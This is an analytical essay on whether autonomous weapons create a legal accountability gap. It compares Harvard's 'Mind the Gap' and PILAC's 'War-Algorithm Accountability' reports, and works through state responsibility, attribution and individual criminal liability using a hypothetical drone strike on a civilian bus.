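# Naz Modirzadeh and the debate over an accountability gap for autonomous weapons

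## What is the accountability gap, and what did each Harvard report set out to do?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The "accountability gap" is the claim that such a weapon could cause unlawful harm for which no one could be held legally responsible. Human rights groups have used this claim to argue for a treaty banning the most autonomous of these weapons. Some lawyers reply that existing law covers more of these cases than the campaigners say, or that the debate over a ban starts from the wrong question.

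Two reports from Harvard Law School, published sixteen months apart, took very different approaches to the problem. *Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and the law school's International Human Rights Clinic, concluded that courts could rarely punish anyone, or make anyone pay damages, for unlawful killings by fully autonomous weapons, and that states should ban the weapons before armies have them. In *War-Algorithm Accountability* (2016), Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh asked who should be held accountable for any software that warring parties use, in weapons or elsewhere.

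Naz Modirzadeh is a professor of practice at the law school and the founding director of its Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (PILAC), which published the 2016 report. Gabriella Blum, a professor of human rights and humanitarian law, was PILAC's faculty director at the time, and Dustin Lewis was a senior researcher there. All three signed the report, so its arguments belong to all of them. In a review that shares the report's title, *War-Algorithm Accountability*, Anderson (2016) warned readers not to confuse PILAC with the clinic. The clinic litigates, takes part in treaty negotiations and advocates for clients and affected communities. PILAC is a research programme whose staff brief governments, armed forces and humanitarian agencies on the law of war.

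### A convoy and a bus

A hypothetical case shows what the argument is about. An army wants to destroy a convoy of enemy military trucks on a country road. A commander approves the use of an autonomous weapon, an armed drone that searches a set stretch of the road for vehicles matching the convoy, and an operator launches it. Programmers at the private company that built the drone wrote the software that tells military trucks from other traffic. Some time after the launch, the software classifies a civilian bus as one of the trucks, and the drone attacks it and kills the passengers. The commander, the operator and the programmers all meant the drone to hit the convoy. None of them chose the bus as a target or knew of the attack in time to stop it.

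If a soldier had recognised the bus for what it was and fired anyway, the soldier would have committed a war crime. In the hypothetical case, the passengers also die, but no human decided to kill them. Human Rights Watch and the clinic call such events "criminal acts", meaning unlawful acts that would be crimes if someone had committed them with intent.

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how wars are fought. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets and attack only the latter. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. A breach of these rules can have two separate kinds of legal consequence, and the debate depends on distinguishing them.

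One is state responsibility. As the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarises the rules, a state must stop any breach of international law attributable to it, such as one committed by its own agents, and make reparation for the injury. State responsibility does not send anyone to prison. The other is individual criminal responsibility, a person's liability to trial and punishment for international crimes such as war crimes. A prosecutor has to prove both an act and a mental element, the intent or knowledge that makes the act a crime. A state may therefore owe reparation for an attack of which no individual is guilty, and people who disagree about the accountability gap often disagree about how much that reparation would be worth.

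### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch and the clinic had already called for a ban in a 2012 report, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots adopted the demand when it launched in April 2013. The 38-page *Mind the Gap* develops one argument for a ban.

It concerns the "fully autonomous weapon", which would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Robotic weapons fall roughly into three groups by how much control a person has. A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only on a person's command. One with a human "on the loop" can fire by itself, but a supervisor can override it. One with the human "out of the loop" operates without any human involvement. Human Rights Watch and the clinic counted out-of-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, along with any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. They wrote in 2015 that no such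 weapon existed yet, but they saw precursors in systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which responds automatically to incoming munitions. The drone in the invented case would qualify because nobody supervises its choice of vehicle.

*Mind the Gap* then deliberately narrows the question to personal accountability, a term it applies to companies as well as human beings. It acknowledges that state responsibility is also a form of accountability, and would be relatively easy to assign to the state using the weapon, but sets it aside. Its reasons are partly about the purposes of punishment. Punishing a particular offender deters that offender and others, and shows victims that someone has been condemned for the wrong done to them. It also keeps blame from settling on a whole people, which can feed revenge after a war. The report also argues that the law already requires personal accountability.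 The Fourth Geneva Convention and Additional Protocol I oblige states to prosecute grave breaches such as wilfully targeting civilians, and human rights law gives victims a right to a remedy.

They then applied that standard to operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers, first under criminal law and then under civil law. They used the United States as the test case for civil law because it is generally friendly to litigation and a leader in the technology. They found obstacles to accountability nearly everywhere. Their two recommendations were that states prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding international instrument, and that they do the same in their national laws and policies.

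The size of the gap depends on the standard of accountability. The authors require accountability to both deter and deliver retribution, so compensating the bus passengers' families without finding anyone at fault would leave the gap open. A reader who cares most about families receiving compensation, or about armies changing their conduct, will find a smaller gap in the same facts. The authors argue for their standard at length, and the treaty duties they cite are real. But a duty to prosecute war crimes applies only when someone has committed one, and whether anyone did so in the case of the bus is disputed.

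### From weapons to war algorithms

The PILAC report is much longer and has a different purpose. Anderson put the volume at 244 pages, with the report itself taking up about 100. Most of the rest is two appendices recording what individual states said about autonomous weapons at meetings in Geneva in 2015 and 2016. The meetings were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular arms. *Accountability for Algorithmic Autonomy in War* (Blum, Lewis and Modirzadeh, 2016), which introduced the report to readers of the national security site Lawfare, described it as a resource for policymakers, technologists, lawyers and advocates. The report profiles more than three dozen weapons and platforms that commentators have called autonomous, compares the definitions of five states, and lists over 400 works on the subject.

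The PILAC report centres on a new term, "war algorithm". Its three authors define this as an algorithm that exists as computer code, takes effect through a constructed system, and is capable of operating in relation to armed conflict. A constructed system might be a gun turret, a missile system or a vehicle with or without a crew. The authors worried that such a system could help make a decision and carry it out with no further human intervention. The drone's targeting software is a war algorithm, and so is software that guards or transports detainees or helps to provide medical care in a war zone.

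This definition is extremely broad. A route planner for supply lorries can meet the three conditions as well as the drone does, and the definition doesn't indicate which of the two needs stricter rules. Lewis explained the reason for starting so broadly in *War algorithms and international law*, an interview for PHAP, an association of humanitarian professionals. Attention to the technical ingredients might show what *can* be regulated, which might then help people work out what *should* be. That order is sensible, though it leaves the harder question of what should be regulated for later.

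Modirzadeh and her co-authors also define accountability broadly. They start from a "duty to account" for the exercise of power, here the power to design, develop or use a war algorithm. That duty can fall on states, armed forces, developers, operators, lawyers, industry bodies and members of organised armed groups, among others. The definition does not require a guilty verdict, or even a wrongful act.

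*War-Algorithm Accountability* divides the field into three parts, adapting a scheme that a committee of the International Law Association, a learned society, devised for the accountability of international organisations. The first part is state responsibility, and the second is individual responsibility for international crimes. The third, "scrutiny governance", covers monitoring, review and regulation that do not depend on proving anyone liable, such as independent monitors, codes of conduct and software designed to be auditable. The scheme includes state responsibility, which *Mind the Gap* sets aside, but has no separate heading for civil suits, which fill a whole chapter of *Mind the Gap*.

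### The quarrel with "autonomous weapons"

PILAC introduced a new term because it thought the one diplomats already used, "autonomous weapon system", had prevented progress. That term could mean anything from an automated component of an ordinary weapon to a platform that could sense, learn and launch attacks based on what it had learned. IHL lawyers can usually begin to assess a weapon without knowing its engineering, by finding the relevant rule and applying it to the circumstances. But they have to know roughly what kind of thing they are classifying, and the existing term left that unclear. States also disagreed about whether the standard should be "meaningful human control", "meaningful state control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment". And much of the technology is modular, so the same component can serve in a weapon or in something else, and rules for weapons alone might not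 cover it.

The authors made a similar complaint about the supposed contest between those who would "ban" and those who would "regulate". Many thoughtful contributors belonged to neither camp, and the camps themselves had not agreed on what they wanted to prohibit or regulate. In the report's summary and conclusion, the authors endorse neither side and do not claim that existing law is enough.

This criticism applies only partly to *Mind the Gap*. Human Rights Watch and the clinic defined the weapons they were discussing, and one can take a weapon that fits their definition and ask whether a court could convict its operator. But the definition is weak because it depends on "meaningful human control". The PILAC authors observed in 2016 that about two dozen states had endorsed the phrase while its contours remained undefined. It is therefore unclear whether a supervisor with ten seconds to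 override an attack has such control.

Definitions of autonomous weapons are still unsettled. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes them as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs, which differs from the test used in 2015. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed definition as a current problem for the American military.

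Opinion on scope has moved toward the PILAC authors' view. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, report that recent United Nations discussions have added a forum on military uses of AI in general. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN exchanges that June, covers AI in decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. The question of an accountability gap now extends well beyond the weapons that *Mind the Gap* described, though these developments don't settle whether a gap exists.

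"War-Algorithm Accountability" argues that some war algorithms seem to challenge four concepts on which the law of armed conflict and its systems of accountability rest: attribution, control, foreseeability and reconstructability. Attribution is the link between an event and the state or person responsible for it. Control is the power to direct the system or stop it. Foreseeability is whether someone could have expected the event beforehand, and reconstructability is whether investigators can establish afterwards why the system did what it did. Software that learns is the hardest case, because people may find its "choices" difficult to anticipate or explain. A lawyer for the bus passengers would face all four problems. The two Harvard reports are closer on these difficulties than their reputations as advocacy and scholarship might suggest.

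The two reports do not argue with each other. PILAC's executive summary mentions the 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and the clinic as preceding the campaign for a ban. Neither the summary nor PILAC's concluding section names *Mind the Gap*, so a comparison has to be drawn from the two reports themselves. The summary also says the campaigners believed that fully autonomous weapons could never comply with IHL. *Mind the Gap* made a different argument in 2015, one that applies even to a weapon that obeys the law nearly all the time. If such a weapon attacked a bus on a rare occasion, there could be nobody to punish.

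### What Modirzadeh has said since

Modirzadeh's later contributions have also been mostly joint and have kept to the wider frame. The September 2016 Lawfare article called state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility "vitally important regimes that should not be discounted", and urged readers to consider less conventional routes as well. That November, Modirzadeh and Lewis presented the report to legal experts and humanitarian practitioners. According to PHAP's *Expert Briefing*, they discussed guarding detainees and delivering aid as well as autonomous weapons.

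In April 2017 the Pentagon set up an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, whose first task was to help analysts get through drone video from Iraq and Syria. In a second Lawfare article, *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic-Warfare Team*, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2017) pointed out that labelling such footage might sound harmless but could affect whether a person on the screen counts as a civilian or a combatant, and hence whether soldiers may lawfully attack that person. The software does not fire weapons itself, and they concluded that a focus on weapons was "too constrictive". They added that human decision-makers are trained beforehand and held accountable afterwards, both imperfectly, and that it was not clear what training or accountability meant for a war algorithm.

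In *AI Initiative Supporting Independent Analysis on the Algorithms of War* (2018), Hwang announced a $280,000 grant for further research, a two-year programme under Modirzadeh and Lewis. The programme was to compare how different countries design and deploy war algorithms and to explore ways of testing them against international law. PILAC has since continued this line of work with *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict* (Lewis and Wiheba, 2026), which considers whether states may appropriately rely on AI for the humanitarian activities that IHL regulates.

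Modirzadeh spoke in her own name on 28 February 2025, at a workshop on AI and IHL that PILAC organised with Egypt's mission to the United Nations and the African Union's legal office. More than 90 diplomats attended. According to Harvard Law School, she said, "At its core, IHL is about human beings," and added that this can get lost in abstract discussions of law, and even more easily in discussions of AI. She asked what roles and responsibilities humans have in keeping AI a tool for upholding the law, and how its use affects people caught up in war. In the published remarks, she takes no position on whether there is an accountability gap. She said the day was for open inquiry, and that PILAC assumes that all states make and interpret international law.

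## Can a state be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does?

A state can usually be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, and neither Harvard report denies this. Human Rights Watch and the clinic rejected state responsibility as a solution because it punishes no specific offender, but they conceded that responsibility could be assigned "relatively easily to the user state" and that this might change how the state behaves. On this question, the two reports disagree about what counts as accountability but hardly at all about the law. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, uses "accountability" as PILAC does. It describes state responsibility as a collective responsibility that complements criminal trials, and says the two together help to prevent an accountability gap.

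The claim "relatively easily" still needs testing. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, remarks that *Mind the Gap* simply asserts the point. The PILAC authors divide the process of holding a state responsible into five steps: find the rule, identify a breach, attribute the breach to the state, consider any excuses, and impose a remedy. Lawyers look for the general rules on these matters in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, completed in 2001. Most treat the articles as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

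### The rule and the breach

Distinction is the obvious rule for the bus. A lawyer for the passengers would also invoke precautions, the duty to do everything feasible to check a target before attacking it. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. "War-Algorithm Accountability", a 2016 PILAC report, noted that nobody had authoritatively settled whether war algorithms could apply that presumption. If the drone's software is 70% sure that a vehicle is a military truck, someone must have decided beforehand whether 70% is enough to fire.

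States also have duties that apply long before launch. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, cites Article 36 of Protocol I, which requires a state acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Boutin also reads the Geneva Conventions' general duty to respect the law as a duty to train algorithms to legal standards and not to adopt systems that cannot meet them. A state can breach these duties without injuring anyone. An army that bought the drone without a serious legal review may have broken the law before the bus set out, and buying a weapon is clearly an act of the state. However, Article 36 binds only parties to the protocol, and the United States is not one.

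Lawyers have not settled whether the attack itself violates the principle of distinction when an army hits civilians by mistake. The basic rule doesn't mention intent, while the matching war crime requires a wilful attack. Some scholars infer that the army broke the rule when the missile hit the bus, whatever anyone intended or believed. Others reply that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent, and that an honest and reasonable mistake removes it.

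Pacholska finds somewhat more support for the view that intent matters. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of very few bodies empowered to judge states for violations of IHL, accepted that Eritrean shelling might have destroyed civilian property but found insufficient evidence that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the English High Court, ruling on arms exports to Saudi Arabia, described distinction as a ban on *intentional* attacks against civilians. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions. This authority is limited, and the High Court may not have needed its remark to decide the case.

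In practice, the duty to take precautions often decides whether a state is responsible. Pacholska imagines villagers carrying machetes who flee an attack at night towards a base with an automated defence system, which flags them as a threat. If the commander has human sentries check, the sentries confirm the threat, and nothing more was feasible, then the order to fire arguably breaches no rule, though the villagers die. If the system fires without any such check, the state has breached both the duty to take precautions and the principle of distinction. The legal test is whether the commander did enough to verify the target, regardless of whether a sensor or a sentry made the mistake.

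The drone over the road is more like the system that fires by itself, because nobody checked the bus. But the army might answer that no check was feasible at that distance, or that the enemy was jamming its communications. The dispute would then be over whether it was reasonable to send this drone to this road, knowing that nobody could look before it fired.

Recent scholars of AI errors mostly lean towards such a test, under which the state must have acted in good faith and as a reasonable state would have with the information available beforehand. With an autonomous weapon, much of the evidence would concern preparation, such as the quality of the training data, the realism of the tests, the protection against hacking, and whether the army used the weapon in conditions like those of the tests. IHL sets no minimum accuracy for target-recognition software. For systems that could start a war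 by mistake, there is also an argument for "an abundance of caution", with very high confidence levels and trials against hostile software, but states have not agreed to be held to that standard.

So the passengers' government would not have to prove what the commander or programmers had in mind to show a failure of precautions. It could still lose if the army had been careful. Pacholska accepts that this leaves a gap, but attributes it to IHL's unsettled treatment of mistakes, which is much older than AI.

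### Whose act was it?

Autonomy seems most likely to cause trouble at the attribution step. A state can act only through people. Under the 2001 articles, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own, even when they exceed their orders. Some works therefore treat attribution as straightforward, and Boutin lists *Mind the Gap* among them. Boutin worries that the articles presuppose *human* conduct. If an operator had no real influence over what the machine did, it is doubtful whether the operator did anything that a court could attribute to the state.

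A few scholars go further and argue, as Pacholska reports, that a state is not responsible for what a fully autonomous machine does unless it has direct and effective control over the machine's conduct. The International Court of Justice used the demanding test of effective control in 1986 to decide whether the United States was responsible for the acts of the Contras, a Nicaraguan rebel force outside the American military. The test does not apply to a state's own soldiers, and the commander who approved the drone is a soldier. The objection therefore works only if one treats the drone as a kind of outside fighter whom the state has engaged, which is unnecessary while a soldier decides to launch it.

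Boutin looks for the relevant human conduct higher up. Where an operator controls the system, the operator's acts count. Where a system runs by itself once activated, as some air defences do, the decisions to deploy it and set its limits count instead. An override button adds almost nothing to the operator's control if it leaves them only a few seconds and little idea of the situation. Software that recommends targets for a person to approve falls in between, and whether the approval counts depends on how much real judgment the person exercised. The drone runs by itself once launched, so the state is responsible for what happens to the bus through the decisions of whoever approved the mission and chose the stretch of road. Boutin concludes that states face no "responsibility gap".

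Pacholska reaches the same result more directly. A commander who cannot foresee that a weapon will engage only lawful targets should not use it, so using it was the wrongful act, and the commander's acts count as the state's. Boutin thinks attribution arguably needs a causal link between what a person did and the breach, while Pacholska says the law requires none. This disagreement hardly matters in the bus case, because the launch plainly contributed to the deaths. It would matter for a weapon that rewrote its own rules of operation long after anyone had last touched it.

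No such weapon exists, but Pacholska proposes treating it as an agent of the state, so that the state would be responsible for its actions much as it is for a soldier's. The reason is partly fairness, because the state's responsibility would otherwise depend on finding fault with a commander who may have used a properly tested weapon in the conditions for which it was tested. Pacholska acknowledges that this is a proposal for future law. Boutin is wary of a similar approach because it suggests that AI systems have agency of their own, and would rather keep the focus on human decisions.

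Proof is a separate problem. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which deals with cyber operations begun by AI, distinguishes between whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. Evidence on one of these points does not establish the others. Under the paper's scheme, deployment triggers state responsibility, and a documented authorisation identifies the unit or commander that activated the system. The scheme fits the drone well if the army kept such a record and someone outside the army can obtain it.

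### Excuses and payment

A state might plead force majeure, meaning that an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to obey the rule. It loses this excuse if its own conduct helped cause the situation or if it had assumed the risk. According to Pacholska, lawyers usually accept a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, but a design failure that the state overlooked could make it responsible under Article 36.

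The bus fits neither description neatly. No part of the drone broke, but its software made the kind of error that such software sometimes makes, so an army that launches it has a weak claim to be surprised. The army would have a much better excuse if the enemy had hacked the drone despite sensible security. Pacholska warns against treating every failure of military AI as a "technical error", which lawyers have not traditionally regarded as a breach of IHL. Doing so would give armies an excuse for failures that their testing is supposed to catch.

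If the state has no excuse, it owes reparation. The ICRC's *State responsibility*, an outline in its online casebook, bases a warring party's duty to pay for violations on Article 3 of the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907 and Article 91 of Protocol I. Both make the party responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. In international law, though, the claim normally belongs to the victims' state. The passengers' government may pursue it, ignore it or trade it away in a peace settlement. In a civil war, the passengers may be citizens of the state that killed them, which may leave no other government to claim on their behalf.

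*War Torts* (2016), by the American law professor Rebecca Crootof, proposes a way to avoid the argument over care. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer pays damages without any criminal conviction. Crootof would make states strictly liable for serious violations of IHL that their autonomous weapons commit, so they would pay even if nobody intended the harm or was careless. The army would owe compensation for the bus however good its tests had been. States have not adopted such a rule. They would also have to accept that a reasonable mistake can still be a violation. Otherwise the two sides would still argue over whether the army had been careful enough.

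Human Rights Watch and the clinic had already ruled out strict liability because they thought it would provide neither deterrence nor retribution. They are right about retribution but less convincing about deterrence, since a government that has to pay for every bus its weapons mistake for a military target has a reason to buy better software or to keep a person watching the road.

### What states accept and what they do

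States have accepted the principle, at least in general terms. In 2022 the CCW's group of government experts on autonomous weapons reported that every internationally wrongful act of a state, including one that might involve such weapons, "entails international responsibility of that state". Pacholska quotes this passage as a sign that governments have stopped neglecting the subject. In July 2026 a legal analysis in Alternatives Humanitaires, a humanitarian affairs journal, still gave this principle as the law for wrongful acts involving AI.

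However, the 2022 sentence commits states to rather little. It repeats the opening principle of the 2001 articles and applies it to a new technology. A government can endorse the sentence and still maintain that hitting the bus was a reasonable mistake, and therefore not a wrongful act.

The weakest part of state responsibility is enforcement. In December 2015, at an international conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, the parties to the Geneva Conventions failed to agree on a new forum for compliance with IHL. The forum would have been voluntary and could not have judged anyone. The PILAC authors acknowledged that this failure could be interpreted in several ways, but thought it at least pointed to a lack of political will to "cast more light on IHL compliance". They concluded that even existing rules that seem adequate are not dependably enforced against states, and that findings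 of state responsibility are "relatively rare" in practice.

Armies sometimes pay for civilian deaths, often *ex gratia*, without admitting liability. Pacholska notes that states pay for many obvious violations in the same way. A payment therefore doesn't show whether the attack was lawful, and it sets no precedent for later attacks.

On 3 July 1988 an American cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. The United States suggested that a mistaken act of self-defence might not make it legally responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree. Relatives of the dead sued in the United States, but in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court held that the law barred the suit because the claims arose from combat.

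Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, with $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. It expressed deep regret but did not admit legal liability.

People on the ship decided to fire, so nobody could doubt that the attack was an act of the United States. That made the case easier than the bus in one respect, but the families still waited more than seven years, and no international court decided whether an honest mistake of that kind breaks the law. The families also had a government that was willing to sue and could invoke civil aviation treaties, which would not be available to the passengers of a bus.

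## Can any individual be convicted?

A payment from the state would not settle whether anyone should stand trial for the deaths on the bus. Both Harvard reports approach that question through a sentence from the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War: "Crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities". The judges were rejecting the defence that international law binds only states. Human Rights Watch and the clinic answer that robots are not men, and warn that fully autonomous weapons could be a step backward for international criminal law. The PILAC report calls the sentence a foundational tenet of that law, and says learning systems may become increasingly hard to reconcile with it.

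### The drone, the operator and the programmers

Human Rights Watch and the clinic accept that a fully autonomous weapon could carry out the act that a war crime requires, for instance by attacking civilians. But it could not intend anything, and international courts generally try only human beings. Even if states changed that rule, a conviction would be pointless, because a machine can't suffer a punishment or learn from it. Very few scholars think prosecuting the weapon itself would be useful.

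A prosecutor would next consider the commander and the operator. The drone could be compared to a soldier under the commander's orders or to a rifle fired by the operator, but the commander never ordered it to attack a bus and the operator did not expect it to hit one. Human Rights Watch and the clinic think the choice of comparison makes no difference. A court could convict either person only if they launched the drone to commit a crime, or at least knew that it would commit the criminal act, and the same standard applies to the programmers. In the bus case they all meant to hit the convoy, so none of them is guilty. Even if someone had a criminal purpose, the operator and the programmers could blame each other, since both give the machine something like orders.

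Scholars who favour other remedies reach much the same conclusion. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, expects that in many cases no human will have the intent that existing doctrine requires. Crootof thinks that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody *should* be criminally liable for those violations. Human Rights Watch and the clinic would find the second claim much harder to accept.

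### Four obstacles to command responsibility

Command responsibility looks more promising because it punishes an omission. A superior is criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, even if the superior never wanted them to happen. Human Rights Watch and the clinic see four obstacles to applying it to autonomous weapons.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. The drone can't form intent, so its attack on the bus is not a crime, and the commander can't be convicted for it under this doctrine.

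The commander must also have known of the crime or had reason to know. Actual knowledge would require the drone to report its target before firing. If a supervisor could then review the target and veto the attack, the weapon would no longer count as fully autonomous. Without actual knowledge, the prosecutor must show that the commander had information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry", in the words of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Human Rights Watch and the clinic ask whether one machine's error would put a commander on notice about every machine with the same software. They also ask whether a machine's mistaking a civilian for a fighter would warn the commander that it might later misjudge proportionality. If the attack on the bus was the drone's first such error, and its tests had gone well, the commander had no warning.

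The commander must also have been able to prevent or punish the crime. A drone can't be punished, and it may be impossible to stop because it fires faster than a person can react or because the communications link is down. The commander could have kept it on the ground, but Human Rights Watch and the clinic argue that doing so when no crime was foreseeable would undermine the point of having the technology.

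Finally, the commander must have had effective control, not just formal authority. The commander approved the drone's mission, but nobody could call off the attack in time. This obstacle largely repeats the previous one, because the courts define effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes.

The absence of a crime is the hardest of these obstacles. The problem of what commanders knew depends much more on the facts, and partly on how the weapon is defined. If an army tests its drones carefully and records their errors, its commanders will receive more warnings, and there will be more grounds for holding them liable.

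Human Rights Watch and the clinic also argue that autonomous weapons would create an "accountability-free period". A court can convict a soldier who commits a crime even if the commander had no reason to expect it, but when a machine does something similar, there is nobody to convict until a commander is on notice. Until then, the machine could repeat its unlawful acts without any human having a duty to stop it.

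Suppose the drone attacks a second bus a week later. If news of the first attack had not reached the commander, the second would also fall within this period. If the news had arrived, the commander would have launched the drone despite knowing the danger. Command responsibility would still not apply, because no subordinate would have committed a crime, so the prosecutor would do better to charge the commander directly for the decision to launch. That charge would depend on whether knowing about a risk is enough to convict.

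### The nearest human

PILAC's "War-Algorithm Accountability" is less categorical. It regards individual criminal responsibility as vital and holds that international criminal law and especially IHL already address many of the concerns about autonomous weapons, but it doubts that they address all of them. A criminal trial examines what one accused person did and thought, while in a system with distributed control many people and machines each determine part of the result. Armies have long used such systems, so the paper doesn't treat the problem as wholly new, but it expects learning algorithms to make it worse.

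Here they cite M. C. Elish, a researcher who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a related problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Similarly, when a highly automated system as a whole fails, the nearest human may absorb the moral and legal blame, whether or not anyone planned it.

The drone's operator pressed the button, so a military court under pressure to convict someone might stop there and never ask who accepted the company's test results. *Mind the Gap* describes the opposite danger, that nobody takes the blame, but both can occur in the same case. The operator could go to prison for an error that the operator could not have foreseen, while the people who made the important decisions are never charged.

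Some evidence for this comes from outside war. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Bo, a researcher in international criminal law, drew on Elish's later work on aviation accidents, where responsibility still centred on the pilot even though automated systems had taken over more of the flying. Bo sees the same tendency in some accidents with self-driving vehicles and fears that war crimes courts could repeat it. At the time of the article, no one had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system, so nobody yet knows which mistake the courts will make.

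### Those who deploy the weapon

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, replied in 2013 to the earlier report by Human Rights Watch and the clinic. He argued that if someone programmed a weapon to commit war crimes, a commander who knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing to stop the weapon's use would be accountable. So would a commander who learned of the crime later and took no action against the people responsible. Charles Dunlap, a retired American general and military lawyer, also held in 2016 that those who deploy an autonomous weapon remain answerable for it.

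Human Rights Watch and the clinic can accept most of this, since they agree that a court could convict someone who deliberately used such a weapon against civilians. But the commander in Schmitt's argument is responsible for a crime committed by a human subordinate, whereas nobody programmed the drone to attack a bus. Schmitt's argument shows that a murderer can't escape liability by blaming the machine, but it doesn't cover a case in which nobody committed murder.

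Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who also advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) on war crimes, went further in 2023. He argued in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that having many people involved may make a conviction easier. Digital logs can show who gave which instruction, and only one of those people needs a guilty mind. In his example, an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know it could make this error, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

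An aider normally helps someone else commit a crime, but in this example the officer is innocent and the machine can't commit one. A prosecutor might instead argue that the programmer committed the crime through the unwitting officer. But a programmer who knows that the software confuses two uniforms may not know that it will be used near policemen, let alone want them dead.

Heller is more convincing on whether the culprit must be identified. In the *Orić* case of 2006, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that prosecutors of a commander need not name the subordinates who committed the crimes, as long as those subordinates belonged to a group under the commander's control. So if someone at the drone company had deliberately sabotaged the software, uncertainty about which programmer did it would not necessarily protect a manager who ignored clear warnings. Someone in the group must still have committed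 a crime.

### Compared with what?

Heller concedes that some errors will leave nobody criminally responsible, but he argues that this counts against autonomous weapons only if the gap is larger than the one human soldiers already leave. A bombardier who aims at a military base does not commit a war crime if an unexpected wind carries some of the bombs into a civilian area. A soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank does not commit one either, even if the belief is grossly negligent. In both cases, a commander has no crime to prevent or punish.

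A pilot who flew over the road and honestly mistook the bus for a military truck would also go free. This exposes a weakness in the argument for an accountability gap. Human Rights Watch and the clinic compare the machine with a soldier who commits a crime, but the drone's error is closer to a soldier's mistake, for which the law often punishes nobody. The comparison would be fairer if machines did things that we would take as proof of intent in a human being, such as hunting down people who had plainly surrendered.

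Bo rejects Heller's comparison on several grounds. Armies mostly combine people and software, so it is often impossible to say whether an error was human or mechanical. Programmers choose the data and labels that shape what the software recognises, and the software's recommendations then shape what an officer believes. There are also no reliable figures for human targeting errors with which to compare the software's. An accuracy rate from one set of test data may be a poor guide to how the software will perform in another place.

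Bo also does not accept the existing gap as a given. Mistakes in war often have causes that an army could have fixed, such as poor intelligence or unrealistic estimates of civilian casualties. Each person in the chain can blame someone else, and calling the result a "mistake" can hide a failure of the whole system.

These objections do not fully answer Heller. If human soldiers leave a gap of the same size, the gap alone is a poor reason to ban machines and keep the soldiers, even if one would like to close both gaps. But Heller's test depends on how often each kind of force makes errors for which no one is guilty, and nobody knows that. The scale of the errors also matters, because a fault in the drone's software may be present in every drone the army owns, while one pilot's misjudgment usually ends with one attack.

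### Would recklessness be enough?

A person who consciously takes an unjustified risk is reckless. *Mind the Gap* discusses recklessness only in relation to civil suits and leaves it out of the criminal chapter. This is a serious omission, because recklessness covers the most plausible kind of guilt in the bus case. Suppose the company's tests had shown that the software mistook one bus in fifty for a military truck, and the commander read the results but still launched the drone over a road with a regular bus service. The commander did not want to kill the passengers and did not know that the drone would attack a bus, but knew that it might.

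Whether a conviction is possible depends on the court. The treaties use the word "wilful" for these attacks, and Crootof explains that, depending on the violation, prosecutors must prove either intent or recklessness. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians in *Galić* (2003), a case about the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. The ICC is stricter. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, generally requires intent and knowledge. Knowing a consequence means being aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". One bus in fifty probably doesn't meet that test. Bo, who had examined the mental element of the crime of attacking civilians in a 2021 article, cites a 2008 ICC decision that requires direct intent for crimes of this kind. On that reading, even a commander who was nearly certain that passengers would die might escape conviction if killing them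 was not the aim.

Some tribunals have also convicted people under the extended form of a doctrine called joint criminal enterprise, which makes the members of a criminal plan liable for foreseeable crimes that other members commit outside the plan. The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted it in 1999, and the tribunals for Rwanda and Sierra Leone followed. The Cambodian tribunal refused to apply it, and the ICC has never used it. The doctrine would be little help with the bus, because attacking a military convoy is not a criminal plan.

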